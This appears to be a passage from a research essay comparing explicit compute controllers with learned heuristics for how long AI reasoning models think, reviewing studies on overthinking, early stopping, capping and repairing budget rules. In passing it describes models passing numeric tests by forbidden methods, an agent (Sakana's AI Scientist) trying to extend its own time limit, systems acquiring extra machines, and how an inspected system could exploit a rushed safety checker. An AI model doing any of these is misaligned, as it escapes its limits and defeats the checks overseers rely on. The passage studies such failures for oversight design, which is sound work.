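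*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) points out that two systems can rank problems by difficulty in the same way and still differ in when they persist. R1's written doubts are a clear case of a signal that exists in the reasoning but has little effect on when it ends.

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) later found a milder form of the same problem in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. They warned models in the prompt that information might be missing and told them to stop as soon as they found a gap. Even so, the four models they later trained averaged 1,261 tokens on unanswerable questions and 1,055 on answerable ones. Models typically needed no more than about a quarter of their reasoning to identify the gap. The 83 people in the analysis spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones,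 and recognized the unanswerable ones more reliably than the models did.

The researchers then trained the models with a reward for stopping once they had found the gap:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 · (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 · (n − k)/n

Here n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. Suppose a model correctly declines to answer after 40 sentences and first mentions the gap in the tenth. Its reward is 0.625. If it stops after 12 sentences, the reward rises to 0.917. But a model could also earn 0.975 by writing all 40 sentences and not mentioning the gap until sentence 38, which wouldn't shorten its reasoning at all.

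Tsvilodub and colleagues noticed this flaw and checked whether training had exploited it. Training shortened the reasoning, and the first mention of the gap stayed in about the same place in the 4-billion-parameter models and moved earlier in the 8-billion-parameter one. So training didn't exploit the flaw this time, but no one could have known that from the rewards alone.

With a cruder reward, the models no longer wasted compute but did too little reasoning. The table gives averages over the four models, with changes in accuracy relative to the same models before training.

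| Training reward | Tokens, unanswerable questions | Tokens, answerable questions | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 1,261 | 1,055 | – |
| Correctness only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −0.02 |
| Correctness and stopping at the gap | 591 | 689 | −0.03 |
| Correctness and a plain length penalty | 243 | 275 | −0.09 |

All three rewards made models better at declining unanswerable questions. The plain length penalty saved the most tokens, but models trained with it gave more wrong answers to questions they could have solved. The owner would see the savings on the next bill but might not notice the errors.

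A designer can also leave the trained rule alone and add a separate one to interrupt it. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) looks for a rule that halts reasoning on ill-posed questions as often as possible while wrongly interrupting no more than a chosen share, α, of well-posed ones. With α at 0.05, it would interrupt at most 50 of every 1,000 well-posed questions. This guarantee is useful because wrongful interruptions are the less visible failure. The paper notes that examples for training such a rule are hard to collect because people phrase ill-posed questions in ways that designers don't anticipate.

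### Puzzles that become too hard

Models sometimes do the opposite and stop early on hard problems. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. The models used more thinking tokens as the puzzles grew, but began to use fewer near the size at which their accuracy fell to zero, even though most were well below their token limits. The drop in thinking tokens was largest for OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

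A good explicit controller would do something similar. If no amount of thinking within the budget can raise the chance of success above zero, each pass has a VOC of −0.02, and the controller should stop at once. So falling effort counts as too little thought only if more thought would have helped.

Critics disputed whether the models had reached the limit of their ability. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that some River Crossing puzzles in the original experiments had no solution, because the boat was too small for six or more pairs of passengers. The models also had to list every move in the Tower of Hanoi, at about ten tokens each, so a limit of 64,000 tokens fits the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk puzzle but not the 8,191 of a 13-disk one. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop listing moves to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen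 instead asked models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, they nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, but there were only a few trials.

The length of the answer doesn't explain all the failures. Most models failed before nine disks, well within the limit, and Lawsen suggests that they misjudged how much output the limit allowed. In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable puzzles and the largest towers. They also reported that with eight disks, which need 255 moves, the first error typically came at around move 40. Supplying the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

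In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so that it didn't need to write a long answer. The model still failed the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, where it used fewer tokens per request. It did much better on solvable River Crossing puzzles, even with 100 pairs of passengers and a boat for four.

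The researchers also had two copies of the model take turns on the Tower of Hanoi. The pair did worse than the single model, but its token use stayed high. In most trials the copies moved disks back and forth, following the rules but getting no closer to a solution. On the same puzzle, the model therefore used fewer tokens as it failed alone but wasted compute when paired. Its budgeting depended on how the experimenters arranged the conversation, which has no bearing on whether the puzzle is worth more computation.

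Newer models show both patterns on research mathematics. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani et al., 2026) tested models on 113 problems, most of them unsolved. Failed attempts were longer than successful ones for all seven models compared. GPT 5.6 Sol averaged 39,900 tokens when it failed and 18,400 when it succeeded. Most successes were on the easier problems, which explains some of the gap. But among failed attempts, the models used fewer tokens on the hardest problems. Claude Opus 4.6 used 101,700 tokens on problems that people have already solved and 73,900 on those whose solution would be a major breakthrough. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 31,300 and 19,900. Using about a third fewer tokens may have been sensible, since the models had so little chance of solving the hardest problems.

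Stronger models may also budget better. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested ten models on interactive CAPTCHAs. Models that used more thinking tokens tended to succeed less often (the correlation between the logarithm of thinking tokens and the success rate was −0.75). GPT-6 Astra, the strongest, used 319 thinking tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 used 24,015 and solved 32.0% of the tasks. A comparison across models can't show whether the stronger ones budget better or just need less thought. Still, the amount of thinking R1 wasted on questions with missing premises in 2025 is a poor guide to how much the best current models waste.

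### Inputs that waste computation

People can also cause waste on purpose. In 2021 Sanghyun Hong and colleagues studied image classifiers that save computation by answering as soon as an early layer is confident, and showed that slightly altered images could remove nearly all the savings. In 2025 Abhinav Kumar and colleagues developed a similar attack on reasoning models. Fan and colleagues cite this attack as a security consequence of overthinking.

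An explicit controller is open to the same sort of attack if an input can raise the controller's forecast of how much the next computation will help. In either design, a fixed token limit caps only the wasted compute, and what the system does when it reaches the limit can matter more.

### Staying competent with the wrong aim

None of the budgeting rules in these experiments tried to obtain more machines. The clearest evidence that a system can pursue a wrong aim without explicit planning comes from video games. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still jumping over every obstacle.

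The researchers called this goal misgeneralization. The agent was a network trained by reinforcement learning, with no built-in planner, so it is amortized in Millidge's terms. As Millidge predicted, it stayed close to its past behavior, which is why it failed. Nobody could have noticed the problem during training, because reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level earned the same reward.

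A budgeting rule could go wrong in the same way, like the heuristic that keeps requesting machines after they stop improving its answers. The obvious remedy is to vary the training conditions so that the right and wrong aims require different behavior. In 2025, Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that agents misgeneralized less when training concentrated on the levels where their scores were furthest below the best possible, though this didn't always work.

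Many of the research-mathematics problems ask for an exact formula and forbid shortcuts such as numerical integration. Wang and colleagues counted solutions that gave the right number but broke these rules. GPT 5.6 Sol produced 50 of them when it ran inside OpenAI's coding agent, and GPT 5.4 Pro produced 43. The GPT models also attempted more problems, so the counts don't measure how prone each model is to breaking rules. Whatever the models were doing internally, they passed the numerical test often enough while breaking the rules that the test alone would have greatly overstated their ability.

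A model that fills in a missing premise is a borderline case. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) proposes that a model that answers when it should have declined has in effect answered a different question from the one the user asked. If it assumes that a school has 500 students and then calculates correctly, it has answered a question about a different school. The harm depends on whether the user notices the assumption.

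Go programs offer a more direct comparison between a network alone and the same network with search. KataGo, one of the strongest, combines a network with search, much as AlphaGo does. Adam Gleave and other researchers trained an opponent that beats KataGo by letting it surround a group of stones and then capturing the surrounding stones. KataGo's network badly misjudges this danger. The opponent won almost every game against the network alone and more than 97% of games against KataGo with enough search to be superhuman. With much more search, KataGo lost less often but still lost some games.

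So the amortized network failed at least as badly without search, and search corrected only some of its errors. The problem was too little search, since more of it did rescue some games, but a budgeting rule would have difficulty fixing this. The network's confidence was high in the positions where it was wrong, so a rule that allots search by uncertainty would give those positions very little. An explicit controller whose forecasts came from the same network would make the same mistake.

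The table classifies the failures and gives the most likely way for someone to detect each.

| Failure | Class | How people could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning about missing premises (Fan and colleagues) | Wasted compute | Token counts reveal the length, but not an invented premise |
| Two copies moving disks back and forth (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues) | Wasted compute | No progress between turns |
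| Inputs designed to slow a system down | Wasted compute | Delays and higher bills |
| Exam questions that use up a shared budget | Wasted compute on some questions, too little thought on others | Blank or rushed later answers |
| More wrong answers after a plain length penalty (Tsvilodub and colleagues) | Too little thought | Only by checking answers |
| Falling effort on large puzzles (Shojaee and colleagues) | Too little thought, if more would have helped | A simulator that checks each move |
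| Go positions that the network misjudges | Too little thought | Only once the stones are lost |
| Running past the coin | Competent pursuit of a wrong aim | Only after the coin moves |
| Right number, forbidden method (Wang and colleagues) | Competent pursuit of a wrong aim | A second check on the method |
| Company GPUs diverted to mining cryptocurrency | Competent pursuit of a wrong aim | Unusual network traffic and GPU use |

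All the failures in budgeting itself belong to the first two classes, which is some support for heuristics. But the rules in those experiments could only lengthen or shorten a piece of reasoning. An explicit controller with the same two options couldn't have acquired machines either, and none of the experiments ran one on the same questions. The wrong-aim failures came from systems that could act in more ways, including some with no known component that compares values.

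### Rushed checks on other systems

Too little thought usually leads to one wrong answer, but it can do far more harm when the system's job is to check whether another system's actions are safe. As the Scientist AI example illustrated, a budgeting rule that stops a check as soon as the estimated risk looks low can double the rate at which dangerous actions get through, even if the rule has no aim of its own.

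Spending less effort on hard inputs would make this worse, because the actions that most need checking are often the hardest to understand. Suppose a checker catches 90% of simple harmful actions, but only 60% of those so complicated that it stops early. If one harmful action in ten is complicated, the checker misses 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13% of them. If the inspected system learns that complicated actions get less scrutiny and makes all its harmful actions complicated, the share the checker misses can rise to 40%.

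An explicit controller has an advantage here if its utility includes the stakes. Suppose one more pass lowers the chance of a wrong verdict by 0.001, and the controller subtracts 0.02 for running it. If a correct verdict is worth 1, the pass has a value of computation (VOC) of 0.001 − 0.02 = −0.019, so the controller stops. If a wrong verdict would let through damage worth 100, the VOC is 0.1 − 0.02 = +0.08, so it continues. A heuristic learned from ordinary questions would stop in both cases. A designer could train a separate rule on high-stakes checks or state the stakes in the prompt, but how well the prompt works depends on the model's earlier training. When Tsvilodub and colleagues told their 4-billion-parameter models that a task was very important, the versions without extra training added 160 tokens of reasoning on answerable questions, and those trained with a plain length penalty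 added 91.

The designer of either kind of system also has to decide what happens when a check ends without a clear verdict. If the action goes ahead by default, anyone who can make the checker waste its budget can get a dangerous action through. If the action waits for a person to review it, the same attack only causes a delay.

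## Which kind is easier to inspect, limit and correct

An engineer can read and edit the utility, forecasts and menu that make an explicit controller worrying. If the cost of using another team's machines leaves out the work that would be interrupted, the engineer can change the figure from 0.10 to 0.30. A trained network that made the same request would have no such figure to change. So an explicit controller might be the safer choice even if it is more likely to ask for machines. To judge that, we need to know how hard it is in each design to log the reasons for a choice, change the token price, remove an option, cap the computation and repair a mistake.

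### Logging the reasons

Before the first pass in the running example, an explicit controller can log its current probability of being correct (0.70), the probability it forecasts after the pass (0.76) and the penalty for the computation (0.02). Engineers can later check the forecasts against the results. If the controller forecasts 0.76 on 1,000 questions, it should get about 760 right after the pass. Chance alone would rarely move that count by more than about 30, so a count of only 700 would show that the forecasts are too high.

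The threshold rule's log is shorter. It records an uncertainty of 0.30, a threshold of 0.25 and the decision to continue. These entries fully explain the choice, although the reason for using 0.25 is in the designer's training records. The log of a large network, like the controller that Wen and colleagues trained, contains the text the network read and the word "stop", but doesn't show how the text led to that output.

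But an explicit controller usually gets its forecasts from a neural network too. Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute*, describe one called ZIP-RC. They trained language models to use some spare vocabulary entries for forecasting. Each time the model produces a token, the same calculation also gives a probability for every combination of final score and remaining length. Ordinary code then values each set of partial answers that the model could continue:

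utility = E[best final score] − β · (α · E[total tokens left] + (1 − α) · E[tokens left in the longest answer])

β is the price of computation, and α divides that price between total computation and waiting time. The code picks the set with the highest utility, which may mean dropping an answer or starting a new one.

With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, ZIP-RC solved 65.8% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, while a majority vote among three answers solved 53.1% with about the same compute. Manvi and colleagues also tested a simple heuristic that used the same forecasts but dropped any answer with a predicted score below 0.4. It solved 43.3% with slightly less compute. A better threshold might narrow the gap between ZIP-RC and the heuristic, and the gap was smaller with another model, where ZIP-RC solved 60.9% and the heuristic 57.5%.

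Although anyone can read the formula, nobody can tell why the network forecasts a particular score. Before the 1.7-billion-parameter model starts writing, the total variation distance between its forecast and the results of 256 attempts is 0.46, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Some of that difference is noise from using only 256 attempts. The forecasts are better once an answer is finished. They correctly classify 88% of this model's answers as right or wrong, but they catch only 69% of a 1.2-billion-parameter model's wrong answers.

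When a controller calculates the value of each computation, engineers can see how it chooses but not how it produces the estimates it compares. They can still check a forecast of 0.9 against what happens, whereas a learned heuristic that outputs only "stop" gives them no prediction to check.

Logged estimates also explain a choice only if the system used them to make it. ZIP-RC's code calculates the choice from its estimates, so they do explain it. In the Meta-Reasoning Agent, one model call rates the options and another turns the recommendation into instructions, and the second call might give the ratings little weight. An engineer could test this by swapping the "high" and "low" ratings before they are passed to the second call. If the system still picks the same options, the ratings don't explain its choices.

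### Changing the token price

To change how heavily an explicit controller penalizes computation, an operator edits one number, such as β in ZIP-RC. The same change requires a new threshold for the threshold rule, and a network trained to maximize accuracy minus a computation penalty may need retraining if the penalty's weight changes.

Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (2026), in *Same Beliefs, Different Policies*, reduce that work by separating what a controller predicts from what its owner wants. Their method, BELT, starts with a reasoning model whose parameters stay fixed. The researchers interrupt its recorded solutions after every fourth block of reasoning, force an answer and grade it. A probe, in this case a small network, then learns to predict four things from the model's internal activity:

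- Now: whether an answer given at this point would be correct.
- End: whether the answer will be correct if the model finishes by itself.
- Later: whether a correct answer will be available at any later point.
- Same: whether the current answer matches the one the model will finish with.

The price of a token has no effect on whether any of these is true, so the probe can learn them without a price. The researchers then freeze the probe and fit a simple rule that stops with probability

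σ(w · x + b)

where x is the probe's output, w is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. They choose w and b to maximize the average of correctness minus λ times the number of tokens, where λ is the token price. At a λ of 0.00001, a solution of 5,000 tokens loses 0.05. For a new price, the owner can either refit w and b, which an ordinary processor can do, or keep them and move the threshold at which the rule stops.

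Ni and colleagues trained the probe for Qwen3-1.7B on data from 3,918 mathematics questions. The main test used 1,025 questions from five other mathematics collections, all with whole-number answers. They repeated the experiment with OLMo-3-7B-Think. The strongest competing method was OS-Pruner, by Mohammed Ehab and colleagues. It trains a whole controller directly on correctness minus a penalty for computation, so the full version has a separate network for each of five penalty sizes. Its code wasn't public, so Ni and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description.

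| Method | Tokens saved for at most one point of accuracy (Qwen3, OLMo3) | Accuracy with half the tokens (Qwen3, OLMo3) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed token cap | – | 55.4%, 65.8% |
| OS-Pruner, one network | 36.9%, 47.5% | 64.3%, 78.0% |
| OS-Pruner, five networks | 45.2%, 49.9% | 65.3%, 78.3% |
| BELT, one probe | 46.0%, 54.1% | 65.1%, 79.0% |

Without early stopping, the two models averaged 66.7% and 78.6% accuracy. BELT could save 41% and 51% of tokens with no loss of accuracy. These savings figures make every method look better than it is, because the researchers used the test results to choose the settings. When they chose the settings on separate questions, BELT still saved 41–44% of tokens on mathematics with Qwen3 and lost no more than one point of accuracy.

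The probes also worked on tasks they hadn't been trained on. On 549 programming problems, BELT with Qwen3 saved 38% of tokens and lost one point of accuracy. Five OS-Pruner networks did the same, while a single one saved 15% of tokens. In a text game about science experiments, the OLMo3 version cut 85% of the tokens without lowering the score. In a household game where thinking matters much more, the margins of error were too wide to rank the methods.

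Training the same probe directly on correctness minus a compute penalty failed, producing rules that either never stopped early or always stopped at once. In such training, the correction at each stopping point is proportional to π(1 − π), where π is the probability of stopping there. This is 0.25 when π is 0.5 and about 0.001 when π is 0.001, so a rule that hardly ever stops is corrected about 250 times more slowly than one that stops half the time. BELT's predictions don't have this problem, because a wrong prediction produces a large correction whatever the stopping rule does. Keeping beliefs separate from preferences therefore made training more reliable and the compute penalty easier to change.

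The four predictions also contain information beyond confidence. A rule much like an uncertainty threshold, which used only Now and the length of the reasoning so far, saved 9 to 17 percentage points fewer tokens for one point of accuracy. So the model's internal activity contains information about what more reasoning will achieve, though the model may not use it when it sets its own reasoning length.

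One version of BELT is simple enough to read. For Qwen3, its rule has six numbers: a weight for each prediction, a weight for length and a constant. When the penalty on computation is low, length has most of the weight. As the penalty rises, the weight shifts to Same, which favors stopping, and to End, which favors continuing. But Ni and colleagues recommend a different version, which uses 768 unnamed numbers from inside the probe and needs only one fit. With half the tokens, it gives the 65.1% in the table. The readable version gives 60.0% if the owner only moves the threshold and 64.9% if the owner refits it for each penalty. On this test, an owner who is willing to refit can use the readable rule and lose only 0.2 percentage points, although the probe that supplies its predictions is still a network of 16 million parameters.

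### Removing an option

An engineer can prevent an explicit controller from requesting machines by deleting that option. The controller then chooses the best remaining option, which in the running example is to stop after the first pass.

If a trained rule has a separate output for each option, the engineer can block an option by setting its probability to zero. Manvi and colleagues do this to keep the entries they use for forecasting from appearing in the model's text. The rule will then choose the remaining output it ranks highest. Training may have made "request machines" the top choice without determining whether "stop" or "continue" should rank second, so the engineer has to test the rule again after blocking an option.

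Blocking an option doesn't work when it has no output of its own, as with reasoning in a language model. Many models have a switch that turns off their thinking mode. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, stopped reasoning when this mode was off, or at its lowest setting for the one model that couldn't turn it off. The questions came from two yes-or-no, two multiple-choice and two open-ended mathematics benchmarks. GPT-5.5 judged whether the text around each answer contained a step of inference. Five people labeled a sample of 600 responses and agreed with GPT-5.5 98.8% of the time on average.

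With thinking off, 5% of yes-or-no responses, 46% of multiple-choice responses and 99.7% of open-ended responses still contained visible reasoning. The models had not been told to leave reasoning out of their answers. When the researchers added an instruction to give the final answer directly without any reasoning, the shares fell to 0.1%, 5% and 62%, so most open-ended responses still contained reasoning.

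Much of that reasoning was useful. On open-ended questions, the instruction lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points in the five models with thinking fully off. When the researchers wrote the start of the response to make four of the models answer first, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 32.8%. Continuing to reason would therefore make sense for a controller designed only to produce correct answers. But an owner who needs an immediate answer, and accepts that it will more often be wrong, can't rely on the switch or the instruction to get one.

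How often a model reasons visibly with its thinking mode off also depends on the form of the question. Lei and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B in this mode on multiple-choice questions with numerical answers, and on rewritten versions of the same questions. The model wrote out its reasoning in 87% of responses to the original questions, but in only 37% when it had to judge whether a proposed answer was correct. Accuracy stayed about the same. An engineer who tests the thinking switch on yes-or-no questions could therefore wrongly conclude that it works for all questions.

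An explicit controller built from language models has the same weakness. If an engineer deletes "check the proof" from the controller's menu, a worker can still check the proof while doing something else. Lei and colleagues measured only visible text, so we can't tell how much a model computes internally when it writes just the answer.

### Capping the computation

A hard cap is a separate program that counts tokens or running time and ends the run at a limit. It works equally well on an explicit controller and a heuristic because it doesn't rely on the internal workings of either. The cap has to include usage by everything the system can start, such as workers and other programs. It also has to be somewhere the system can't edit, unlike the time limit that Sakana's AI Scientist tried to extend.

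A cap reduces accuracy because it cuts off reasoning on hard questions as well as wasteful reasoning. With half the tokens, Qwen3 was about 10 points less accurate under a fixed cap than under BELT.

Designers can reduce this loss by training a model to plan for a limit. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added a target such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each question and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the reward

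(1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 · |target − length|

A correct answer that misses its target length by 1,000 tokens scores 0.7, while a wrong answer of exactly the target length scores 0. With limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens, the trained model was 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than s1, which controls length by forcing the model to stop or continue and often cuts it off in the middle of a step.

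On mathematics, the average length was within about 3% of the target, but long and short answers cancel out in that average. The root-mean-square error, which avoids this cancellation, was 18%, so an answer with a 1,000-token target typically missed it by about 180 tokens. The average was off by 21% on general reasoning and 41% on general knowledge. Further training halved the error on general reasoning.

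Aggarwal and Welleck also trained a version that treats the stated length as a maximum. Shorter correct answers get a higher reward, but a correct answer slightly over the limit still gets more than a wrong one, so the limit is soft. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes another reasoning model trained with both rewards, for about 400 steps in total, on limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

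An owner can combine the two kinds of limit by asking the model for 1,000 tokens and setting an outside cap of 1,500. Few answers to mathematics questions should reach the cap. More answers to unfamiliar questions will, and the cap will stop them even when the model's training fails to keep them near the requested length.

### Repairing a mistake

Leaving out a cost, such as that of the other team's machines, is the easiest kind of mistake to repair in an explicit controller. Once the engineer corrects the figure, the controller stops making the request, and choices that don't involve those machines stay the same. To repair a large trained rule, the designer has to add the cost to the training score, retrain the rule and retest everything, because retraining changes numbers that other choices also depend on. A rule that is just a single threshold is easy to change, but the change applies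 to every question.

BELT makes it easier to find out what went wrong. If the probe gives answers a 0.9 chance of being correct and only 70% of them are, the probe needs more training. If its predictions are accurate and the system still stops too early, the compute penalty or the stopping rule is wrong. In a network trained directly on correctness minus a compute penalty, both mistakes look the same from outside.

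If an explicit controller's forecasts come from a network, repairing a forecast also means retraining, and the wrong training can hide a preference inside a forecast. If designers train the estimator on a score that rises when the system obtains machines, rather than on forecast accuracy, it may forecast a 0.95 chance of success with the machines when the true chance is 0.80. The log will then contain a VOC of +0.09 for a request whose true VOC is 0.80 − 0.76 − 0.10 = −0.06, and checking the arithmetic won't reveal the error because only the forecast is wrong. BELT and ZIP-RC avoid this by training their forecasts on recorded attempts, much as the Scientist AI design requires of its estimator.

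Engineers can also detect inflated forecasts by comparing them with results. Out of 100 requests with a forecast of 0.95, about 95 should lead to correct answers, and a count of 80 would show that the forecasts are too high. This check works only for options the system takes. If the estimator wrongly assigns a low value to asking a person for help, the controller never takes that option, and the log never contains a result that would reveal the error. Engineers can make the system try its rejected options on a small share of questions. This takes little compute when the option is one more pass of reasoning, but engineers would not want to test a forecast about seizing another team's machines this way.
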